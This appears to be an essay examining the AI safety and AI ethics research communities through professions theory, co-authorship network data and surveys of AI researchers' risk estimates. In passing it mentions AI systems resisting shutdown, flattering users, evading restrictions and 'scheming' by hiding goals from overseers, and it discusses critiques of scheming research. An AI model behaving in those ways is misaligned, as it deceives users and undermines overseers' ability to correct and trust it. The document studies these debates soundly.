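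The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whom governments consult about a technical problem. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. They can come from several occupations, which makes the idea easier to apply to AI than theories about doctors and lawyers.

### A field without a licence

Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, call themselves a safety researcher or advise a government about AI. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) compares joining the AI safety community to becoming a progressive or a conservative, because people belong by sharing certain concerns. Larson's account therefore fits AI researchers only in part, since they can seek status and resources together but can't legally stop outsiders from doing the same work.

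Abbott's account fits better because he thought abstract knowledge, rather than licences, made a profession. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes his remark that beauticians have licences and estate agents have ethics codes. Abstract knowledge lets an occupation redefine its problems and take over new ones. "Alignment", the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions, is an abstraction of this kind. A chatbot that flatters its users and a future system that resists being switched off can both count as alignment failures, so alignment researchers can take on both. Ethics researchers have an equally broad abstraction in the "sociotechnical system", meaning the technology together with the people and institutions around it.

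AI researchers also have informal ways of deciding who belongs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the AI safety community's equivalents of academia's doctorates and conference acceptances. New members of the AI Alignment Forum, a selective discussion site, must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Someone who fails these tests can still publish a critique of AI safety, but may find it harder to get a job or a grant in the field.

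Theories of the professions work less well when an employer controls the research. Gieryn described scientists protecting their independence from politicians, but the pressure on frontier-lab staff comes from their own companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. Researchers sometimes avoided projects that they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. This is an anonymous account of one company, but it suggests that a lab's published research could be more reassuring than its researchers' own views.

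### Confidence and distance from a technology

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that people's trust in a technology doesn't simply increase as they learn more about it. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, whose accuracy was a political issue as well as a technical one. The people who produced the knowledge about accuracy were fairly unsure of it, because they knew which assumptions it relied on. Those one step away, who were committed to the missiles but didn't produce the knowledge themselves, were the most confident. Doubt was greatest among people further off who distrusted the organisations involved or preferred a rival weapon, such as the manned bomber. The trough is the low point in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

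In AI, the makers are the researchers who train and test models, and the committed users are the executives who sell the models, investors, and businesses that have built products on them. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, the researchers will doubt the models' reliability more than the committed users do. This would count against a simple theory of self-interest, because many lab researchers also have a lot of money at stake. It would fit the explanation that the two groups have different information, since researchers see the failed experiments and customers mostly see the finished product.

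The pattern doesn't translate directly into views about catastrophe, because MacKenzie studied whether people trusted claims that a technology works. An outsider who doubts that AI works well may worry less about extinction because of that doubt, while a researcher who has watched a model evade its restrictions may worry more. Both would appear on the uncertain side of his graph. He also drew the curve only schematically, so survey researchers can't use it to predict how large the differences should be.

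### AI safety and AI ethics as rival claims

The AI safety and AI ethics communities both say companies are building AI without enough care. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the tension between the two communities as a struggle over scarce resources such as public attention and funding. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists financial interests and competition as contributing factors in the divide, but warns against attributing it only to them.

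The two communities also diagnose AI failures differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers blame social and technical systems that reproduce historical injustices. Suppose a company's hiring model keeps rejecting women. A safety researcher might say that its designers rewarded it for imitating past decisions when they wanted good ones, and propose a better training objective. An ethics researcher might ask why the company rejected women in the past, who decided to automate hiring, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. Both could be right, but the company would naturally consult a different kind of expert depending on which diagnosis it accepted.

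Roytburg and Miller think two arguments in particular keep the communities apart. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Money, talent and attention are limited, so critics say that focusing on unlikely future disasters postpones justice for people AI already harms.

The conclusion depends on two premises. The first is that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. This is an empirical question, and public concern about both could rise together if news about one danger makes people take AI's other dangers more seriously. The second is that present harms deserve the attention more, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much researchers can do to prevent it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction could accept the first premise and still reject the second.

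The distraction argument is also a claim to jurisdiction. If discrimination and surveillance are the main dangers, then lawyers, social scientists and representatives of the people affected become essential experts. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) discusses two American policy proposals. A 2022 White House blueprint treated safety partly as preventing discrimination and having independent institutions audit companies. SB 1047, a California bill, concentrated on models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang points out that a model could pass either standard and fail the other. A regulator would want experts on discrimination to apply the first standard, and people who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons to apply the second.

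Safety researchers can reply that extinction would kill everyone, including the people ethics researchers most want to protect. Wang concedes that "safety for whom?" may seem irrelevant to someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake, but he still thinks the question matters because concern for humanity in general can hide how differently AI affects particular groups. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a similar point at a British summit on AI safety in 2023. She asked whether a woman would not find it existential when an abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images.

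Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics work isn't technical enough. An engineer who hears that a system should be "just" or "inclusive" may have no idea what to change in the code. The complaint is partly fair when the engineer is the one who has to act. But it also makes engineering skill a requirement for being taken seriously, which benefits the people who have it.

Ethics researchers can reply that much of their work is technical, including ways to measure a model's fairness and reduce its bias. They can also reply that some problems don't have a technical solution, so demanding one leads people to solve the wrong problem. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) cites research on explainable AI as a precedent. Computer scientists built tools that explain a model's decisions and assumed that these would help people make better decisions. When other researchers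 tested this on people, they found that explanations sometimes made users rely too much on the model and make worse decisions.

One way to tell how much of each complaint is boundary-work is to check whether critics apply it consistently. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count speculative philosophy and governance proposals among the things AI safety researchers produce. A researcher who takes that work seriously but dismisses ethics because it contains no code is using some other criterion, perhaps without realising it. Likewise, an ethicist who worries only that safety work distracts from present harms should welcome a safety rule that would also protect people from those harms. If she opposes it because of who proposed it, rivalry is a better explanation.

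Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that safety researchers often define their field to cover any harm from AI, but that many treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal in practice. This inconsistency resembles Tyndall's flexible descriptions of science, although people can be inconsistent without meaning to keep anyone out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad definition in practice because they think this would do more to reduce harm. It would also bring bias researchers into political discussions about AI safety, and might bring them a share of the field's funding.

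Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, think the picture of two camps is a caricature. One way to check this is to look at records of who works with whom.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, tried to measure the divide between safety and ethics researchers from the authorship of research papers. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors in the same way, based on all their papers, and left those with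 only one paper out of the author network.

Their main result concerns homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They report that 83.1% of the co-authorship links joined people in the same camp. Whether that share is high depends on the share expected by chance.

Suppose ten researchers, five from each camp, have 20 co-authorship links, 16 of them between people in the same camp. Homophily, the share of links within a camp, is then 80%. Only 20 of the 45 possible pairs are within a camp, so random links would give about 44%, and these researchers clearly favour their own side. But if nine of the ten belonged to one camp, 36 of the 45 pairs would be within a camp. Random links would then also give 80%, so that figure would not be evidence of a divide.

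It is possible to estimate the chance level for the real network from two other figures. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links go to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links to other ethics authors. Together with the overall figure, these imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the camps. Each link has two ends, so safety authors hold about 55% of the ends and ethics authors 45%. Random mixing would then produce homophily of

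0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 51%.

The gap between 83% and 51% is large, but the calculation doesn't treat mixed authors as a separate group, although they make up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, or 51%. It can't have excluded them either, because homophily would then be 100%. Pure safety authors have no papers that match an ethics keyword, and pure ethics authors have none that match a safety keyword. Since every paper matches at least one keyword, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written one together. The calculation most likely assigned each mixed author to one side or the other. In that case, the 83.1% is the share of collaborations between people who lean the same way, not, as Roytburg and Miller suggest, between people who work exclusively on one subject.

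The method also creates some homophily by itself, because co-authors share the papers that determine their labels. If two researchers have two papers each and wrote one of them together, that paper is half the evidence for each one's label. Their labels will tend to match even if neither cares about camps. A fairer test would label researchers by their early papers and see whom they wrote with later. Roytburg and Miller have since released their data and code, so other researchers could try this.

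The keywords can also misclassify researchers. "Explainability" counts as a safety term, so a paper about explaining loan decisions to rejected applicants could help classify its authors as safety researchers. "AI governance" counts as an ethics term, even if the paper is about governing AI to prevent extinction. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on papers they had sorted by hand, the safety list wrongly flagged 41% of the unrelated papers and the ethics list 56%. The language model was much better at removing irrelevant papers, and its judgments matched those of human checkers more than 90% of the time. But the labels of the remaining papers still depended on the keywords.

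Roytburg and Miller also claim that very few people connect the two camps. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of bridging connections, but the detailed results concern authors. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 5% of authors with the most connections appeared on 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%.

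| Measure | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Links that join people in the same camp | 83.1% | About 51% (estimated above) |
| Safety–ethics chains that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Safety–ethics chains that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five co-authorship steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

So the concentration arises mostly because a few people write papers with many others, as in most of science, and it is little evidence about the divide between safety and ethics. The claim that the connections are fragile has much the same problem. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, none of the chains ran through the top 1% of those left, but this was also true with random labels.

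The last row of the table gives better evidence of separation, since safety and ethics authors are within five steps of each other less often than chance would predict. Even so, they are within five steps slightly more often than pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0%. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered across many small groups rather than gathered in one tight camp. The large number of mixed authors also supports Bristow and colleagues' objection to the two-camp picture.

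None of this shows why the separation exists. Database and computer vision researchers probably write few papers together because they have different skills and go to different conferences, not because of group loyalty. Roytburg and Miller compared the network only with randomised versions of itself, so their results don't show whether safety and ethics are further apart than two ordinary specialisms. They argue that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the two fields share many themes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who analysed 3,550 papers, also found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But researchers can both care about transparency and still have little use for each other's methods. One may want to trace the computations inside a model, while another interviews people who were refused loans because of a model's output.

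Differences in training do seem to matter. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research with human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Opinions of human-subjects research differed largely because some researchers knew little about it and because the disciplines have incompatible ideas of what counts as evidence. Asked separately what kept them from doing it, participants mainly cited a lack of time, money and people to study. Many technical researchers also criticised their own field for reducing harm to a single number. The study recruited most participants through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so the wider field may be more divided than this sample.

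To find out whether identity plays a part, a researcher would have to measure how strongly reviewers identify with a camp, as Nauroth and colleagues did with gamers. She could then send them the same paper, attributed to safety researchers in one version and ethics researchers in the other. If reviewers who identified strongly with one camp rated the paper lower when it was attributed to the other, specialisation could not explain the difference.

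### How the AI safety community formed

The AI safety community developed largely outside universities. Transformer traces modern work on alignment to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago and whose writings persuaded many of today's researchers to join the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how models work internally, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

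Effective altruism supplied much of the AI safety community's money and, according to Frazier, many of its members. The movement began at Oxford in the 2010s with a focus on charitable giving, and many of its followers later concluded that advanced AI was one of the biggest threats to humanity.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community sustains itself through community-building and knowledge production, which reinforce each other. They studied four activities: community-building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who worries about the ethics of her subject. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about humanity's future, and decides to work on AI risk. She takes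 a job building language models at a technology company, and in the evenings she reads research on the forums about how to make those models safer.

In a career like this, selection and influence are hard to separate. The student was already worried, which led her to the group, but the group then gave her a particular version of that worry, along with reading, friends and a career plan. A different student society might have led her to become an expert on algorithmic discrimination. Ahmed and her colleagues describe how the community recruits and keeps its members, but they didn't track members from before they joined, so their study can't show how much anyone's views changed.

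Some people in the community worry about recruitment. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes the growth of university clubs, retreats and workshops in 2022 and 2023. It warns that organisers who want more people working on AI safety have an incentive to recruit them without checking whether the arguments are sound, and that many organisers aren't experts in either AI safety or machine learning. *Now what*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jokes about a "pyramid scheme" in which people multiply their impact by recruiting others, and points out that if everyone did this, nobody would do the research.

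A community can invite criticism through a prize competition and still control the discussion. In 2022, the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes to people who could change its mind about AI. The fund rewarded disagreement, but it also chose the questions and decided which answers were persuasive. In the podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund*, Bender and Hanna (2022) complained that the announcement was "so deep in its own assumptions". Emily Bender, a linguist, was unlikely to enter a contest whose premises she rejected.

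Ahmed also publicly criticizes the community she studied. The description of a podcast interview with her, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, calls that community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". Her study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that the issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists seems to constrain what computer scientists can say in their mainstream publications. If readers accept this argument, critics from outside computer science may gain standing. That possible benefit is a reason to check how Ahmed and her colleagues chose their examples, just as Katja Grace's ties to effective altruism were a reason to check her survey.

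A more serious limitation is that the study describes only one community. Many academic fields have career advice, shared reading, conferences and sympathetic donors, and ethics researchers have at least some of these too. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell which of the activities are specific to AI safety and which are common among research communities.

### The dispute over insularity

Transformer makes a sharper criticism, that the field's social and financial ties can let groupthink pass for truth and a few ideas dominate research. The researchers, their donors and the lab staff they are supposed to scrutinise often live in the same few cities, and many are friends, colleagues or partners. Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to effective altruism, finances much of the field. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had some reason to avoid the subject.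 By Goldman's reasoning about incentives, this makes the criticism more credible.

In a paper quoted by Transformer, a group of researchers criticised research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real goals from the people overseeing it. They compared it with studies of language in apes 50 years ago, when scientists who wanted their animals to talk read too much into their behaviour. They pointed out that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors, many of whom already expected superhuman AI soon. Agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. The critics wanted more careful experiments because they took the risk seriously, and they didn't conclude that scheming is unreal.

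Mathematical and engineering work can be insular too. Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for this research "misguided" and attributed it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. His criticism shows that people in the community disagree openly, even about its favourite projects.

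Members of the community give practical reasons for working as they do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compares to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. Researchers can get detailed comments within days on forums such as LessWrong. If most academics thought the subject was fringe, early safety researchers probably could not have relied on them to judge their work fairly.

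These are good reasons to publish quickly, but not to avoid outside criticism afterwards. Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't submit to mainstream venues, and one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that this narrowness has also hurt the community politically, because it warned about extinction before building a broad coalition to act on people's fears.

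Frazier disagrees that the community is closed. He describes members from many countries and disciplines, with different financial interests in AI, including some who build it and would lose from strict regulation. But he defines the community so loosely that it is bound to look diverse. He includes people who fear that AI will worsen social, political or environmental problems, and his examples of the community's breadth include a philosopher who studies AI ethics and journalists who cover AI's risks. Transformer mainly describes a much smaller network of researchers and grant-makers in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

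Both descriptions could therefore be accurate. Many kinds of people worry about AI, while a much smaller, more closely connected group produces most of the research on a topic such as scheming.

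## Surveys of AI researchers by employer and field

Several teams have asked thousands of AI researchers what they believe about AI's dangers, something co-authorship records don't show. If material interest shapes people's views, company researchers should be less worried than academics about dangers that could bring their employers lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. They should also be less supportive of rules that would cost their employers money. The prediction is clearer for complaints about a company's electricity use, which can only harm it, than for extinction warnings, which might help or harm it.

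### Company and university researchers in 2024

The most detailed comparison comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a University College London team. The team invited 99,516 people with AI papers on a preprint site to answer questions between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 5.3% of those invited finished it. In the final sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or the public sector.

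The team asked one open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into 51 categories. On other questions, people chose from a list or rated their agreement with a statement. The team expected answers to differ between sectors because employers create different incentives. The table compares their results with what a simple theory of company interest would predict.

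| Subject | Prediction for company researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The public worries too much about AI's risks | Agree more often | They agreed more often |
| Environmental harm as the main worry | Name it less often | 0% in companies, 2% in universities |
| Hype as the main worry | Name it less often | 7% in companies, 4% in universities |
| Jobs as the main worry | Name it less often | 9% in companies, 7% in universities |
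| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | Agree less often | 43% in companies, 47% in universities; no significant difference |

The first two results fit the theory and the next two contradict it. Self-interest could still explain why company researchers dislike hype, since they have to build what the sales department has promised, but it could also have explained the opposite result, since hype raises the value of their shares.

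The gaps are also small, and some may be due to chance. Only about 50 people in the survey named the environment. Even if everyone outside the universities worked for a company, a two-point gap on jobs would be only borderline significant. With 51 categories to compare, two or three differences would be expected to pass a 5% significance threshold even if the sectors didn't differ. O'Donovan and colleagues print the same p-value, 0.00002, for the gaps on hype and the environment and for an unrelated comparison about privacy. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the exact figure may be wrong.

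The result on training data fits the interest theory least well, because a rule requiring permission could cost AI companies a great deal. But many of the company researchers probably worked for employers that train no large models and would lose nothing.

Comparing employers also can't reveal an interest that all AI researchers share. Similar proportions of researchers in every sector thought that computer scientists were best placed to understand AI's risks, a view that favours their own profession. Looking for a shared interest requires comparing the profession with outsiders, as O'Donovan and colleagues did using an official 2023 survey of the British public. 87% of AI researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the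 public.

Two things could explain the gap: people like to think that their work is worthwhile, and someone who sees no good in AI is unlikely to spend a career on it. But the researchers didn't play down particular harms. They and the public chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers' answers weren't all self-serving either, since two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

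### The 5% chance of extinction

AI Impacts asks researchers to estimate probabilities rather than report worries. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI Impacts survey of October 2023. The team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered most of them $50. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

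The survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Employer seems to have made little difference. The median was reportedly 5% in both industry and academia, although industry researchers were somewhat more hopeful overall.

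Two groups can have the same median even when their answers differ, because people tend to choose round numbers. Suppose 35% of academics answer less than 5%, 20% answer exactly 5%, and 45% answer more. If 45% of industry researchers answer less than 5%, 20% exactly 5%, and 35% more, both medians are 5%, even though the academics are more worried. Industry researchers were more hopeful overall, as the interest theory predicts, but hopeful people may also be more likely to take company jobs.

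Grace and her colleagues also asked about extinction directly, using different versions of the question for different people. One group estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, giving a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The second group's estimates were higher, even though the outcome it considered is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely.

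AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey on the grounds that four different wordings got similar answers. The median was never far below 5% or above 10%. But a change of wording that doubles the median is large for someone comparing employers. Employers can still be compared if both groups answer the same version, because the wording should then raise or lower both sets of answers, unless one group is more sensitive to it.

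AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so the opinions are nearly two years old. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the respondents had all published at top AI venues. About a tenth of those invited took part. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article in SMARTmania, reports that 1,489 of the respondents answered a question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Both figures fall within the range that different wordings had produced in 2023, so they don't establish that the median doubled in a year. They also describe the whole sample, so they don't show whether the views of company researchers and academics had diverged.

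### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

In the London survey, only 3.4% of people named existential risk as their main worry. This can be consistent with a median extinction risk of 5%, because one question measures what worries people most and the other measures how likely they think extinction is. People who think extinction is possible but distant may worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

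Grace and her colleagues found a similar order of priorities when they asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked well down the list.

The 3.4% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk these add up to 12%, although the true share must be somewhat lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Nearly 25% mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. So far more people still worried about misuse than about advanced AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe,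 but the gap is much narrower than the 3.4% suggests.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the team's main coder, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories and presents the results as a corrective to media hype about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey partly because an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. Their own field, the social study of science and technology, would gain influence if policymakers followed their advice to concentrate on "sociotechnical risks" instead of speculative ones. Both teams chose questions and headlines that suited what they already thought important.

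The 5% figure may not reflect what respondents sincerely expected. Many people who believed there was a one-in-20 chance of human extinction would probably make it their top concern, even if it were decades away. Some respondents may have chosen 5% because it sounded small but respectable. In a related study that Grace and her colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller.

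### Divisions that matter more than employer

The London respondents' main worries differed more by their beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than by their employer. About half (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable. This eight-point gap is more than double the gap between companies and universities. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who didn't.

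People who expected AGI were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AGI therefore went with more fear in some people and more support for fast development in others, perhaps because both reactions make sense only if the technology will be powerful. Overall, about four in 10 respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025).

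Working at a frontier lab may persuade someone that AGI is coming. If it does, comparing employers only among people with the same beliefs about AGI would remove part of the effect that the comparison is supposed to measure.

Field's survey of 111 experts, described earlier, also found that the experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that people can control and one that saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Grace and her colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher probabilities of disaster, though either could have caused the other. People who did their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

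In the London survey, women were also twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% versus 4%). Social identity theory would explain this by women's attachment to other women, whom biased systems often harm. Self-interest explains it equally well, since a woman who applies for a job may herself be screened by a biased hiring system.

Differences between fields are harder to measure, because each survey has asked a slightly different question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) collect several examples in the journal version of their paper. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 2,652 authors at two machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied. Their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. A 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, who study how computers process language, asked whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century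 at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 people from a target population of 6,323 took part, and 36% of them agreed. The two results are compatible, even though the first group sounds calmer, because a person can give a catastrophe a 2% chance and still consider it plausible.

In another study in the same collection, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups in 2022 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions.

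Professional interest could explain this order, since existential-risk specialists' careers depend on there being such risks. Selection could also explain it, because people who think extinction is likely have the most reason to study it. The samples were small, with only 15 existential-risk specialists, and the uncertainty ranges of the three expert groups overlap widely. The superforecasters had little professional stake in the answer, which is a reason to give their estimates more weight, but they also knew less about AI.

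Political views could complicate comparisons of employers. If companies attracted more conservatives than universities did, for instance, a gap between the two might have more to do with politics than with salaries. The London team compared simple percentages and didn't adjust for political views. Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and examined whether political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption were linked to their views of AI.

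Their results, as O'Donovan and colleagues summarise them, also show why a single scale from calm to worried can mislead. The largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. A company could make its staff more enthusiastic about AI's benefits without making them less afraid of its risks, and a survey only about risks would miss this change.

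Opinion on the pace of development may be changing. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. With so few respondents, the margin of error is more than nine points either way, so this figure is not evidence of a change. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is stronger, but it combines those who want to slow down with those who want to stop.

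### Researchers inside the frontier labs

A large survey of AI authors contains few people from the frontier labs, and the clearest comparison between lab researchers and academics comes from interviews. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. The interviews covered AI that automates AI research, which might then improve faster and faster. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the lab researchers.

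Self-interest could explain the views on both sides. Investors pay more for a company that might soon build AI that improves itself. But 20 of the 25 researchers also named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, so lab researchers who expect explosive growth are describing their own work as dangerous. Lab researchers may also know more because they work with unreleased models.

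Academics have a professional interest in the opposite view. If progress depends mainly on building bigger models, university researchers will matter less, because they can't afford to build them. One person told the London team that "Only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs", the chips used to train AI. In another survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, a view that leaves room for new ideas from academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% of the respondents worked in academia. The survey was done before the spring of 2025, so some respondents may have changed their minds after seeing later models.

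Company leaders publicly predict even faster progress than most experts do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), describing results from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), reports that leaders of frontier companies predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel's median expert expects it to take longer. But the leaders were speaking in public, where customers and investors could hear them, and the experts were answering a survey, so the gap could reflect strategic speech as well as belief.

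The experts also disagree widely among themselves, which an average conceals. The most bullish quarter forecast that drugs discovered by AI would make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least bullish quarter forecast 10%. Averages can also be easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* describes a correction to one result, which the panel's organisers had presented as the probability that AI would progress rapidly by 2030. They had actually asked experts to guess what share of the panel would later say that it had, and the average guess was 23%. The two measures can differ because an expert who was certain that progress would be slow might still expect some colleagues to disagree.

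Lab staff in other interviews were much more alarmed. Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly shares Jacob Coxon's view of the labs, has published conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more.

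These estimates show that some people who know the labs in detail are very worried, even when the labs pay or once paid them, but not how common such worry is. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety team members were over-represented. Palisade had recorded ten more interviews but hadn't yet published them. Mary Phuong, another Google DeepMind researcher, told viewers to be suspicious of her as well, because a lab pays her.

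### People who don't answer and labels that don't fit

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He read the questions and declined, complaining to *Scientific American* that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the survey exaggerated researchers' worry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that optimists are over-represented among AI researchers.

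Grace and her colleagues tried to limit both problems by describing the survey only vaguely in their invitations, and they found no sign that non-response had affected the results much.

Non-response biases a comparison of employers only if it works differently in companies and universities. Suppose that half of the researchers in each are worried about AI, and that 10% of every group replies except worried company researchers, of whom only 5% reply because they fear trouble with their employer. The survey will then show that 50% of academics and 33% of company researchers are worried, even though the true shares are equal. If calm company researchers were less likely to reply instead, the survey could hide a real difference.

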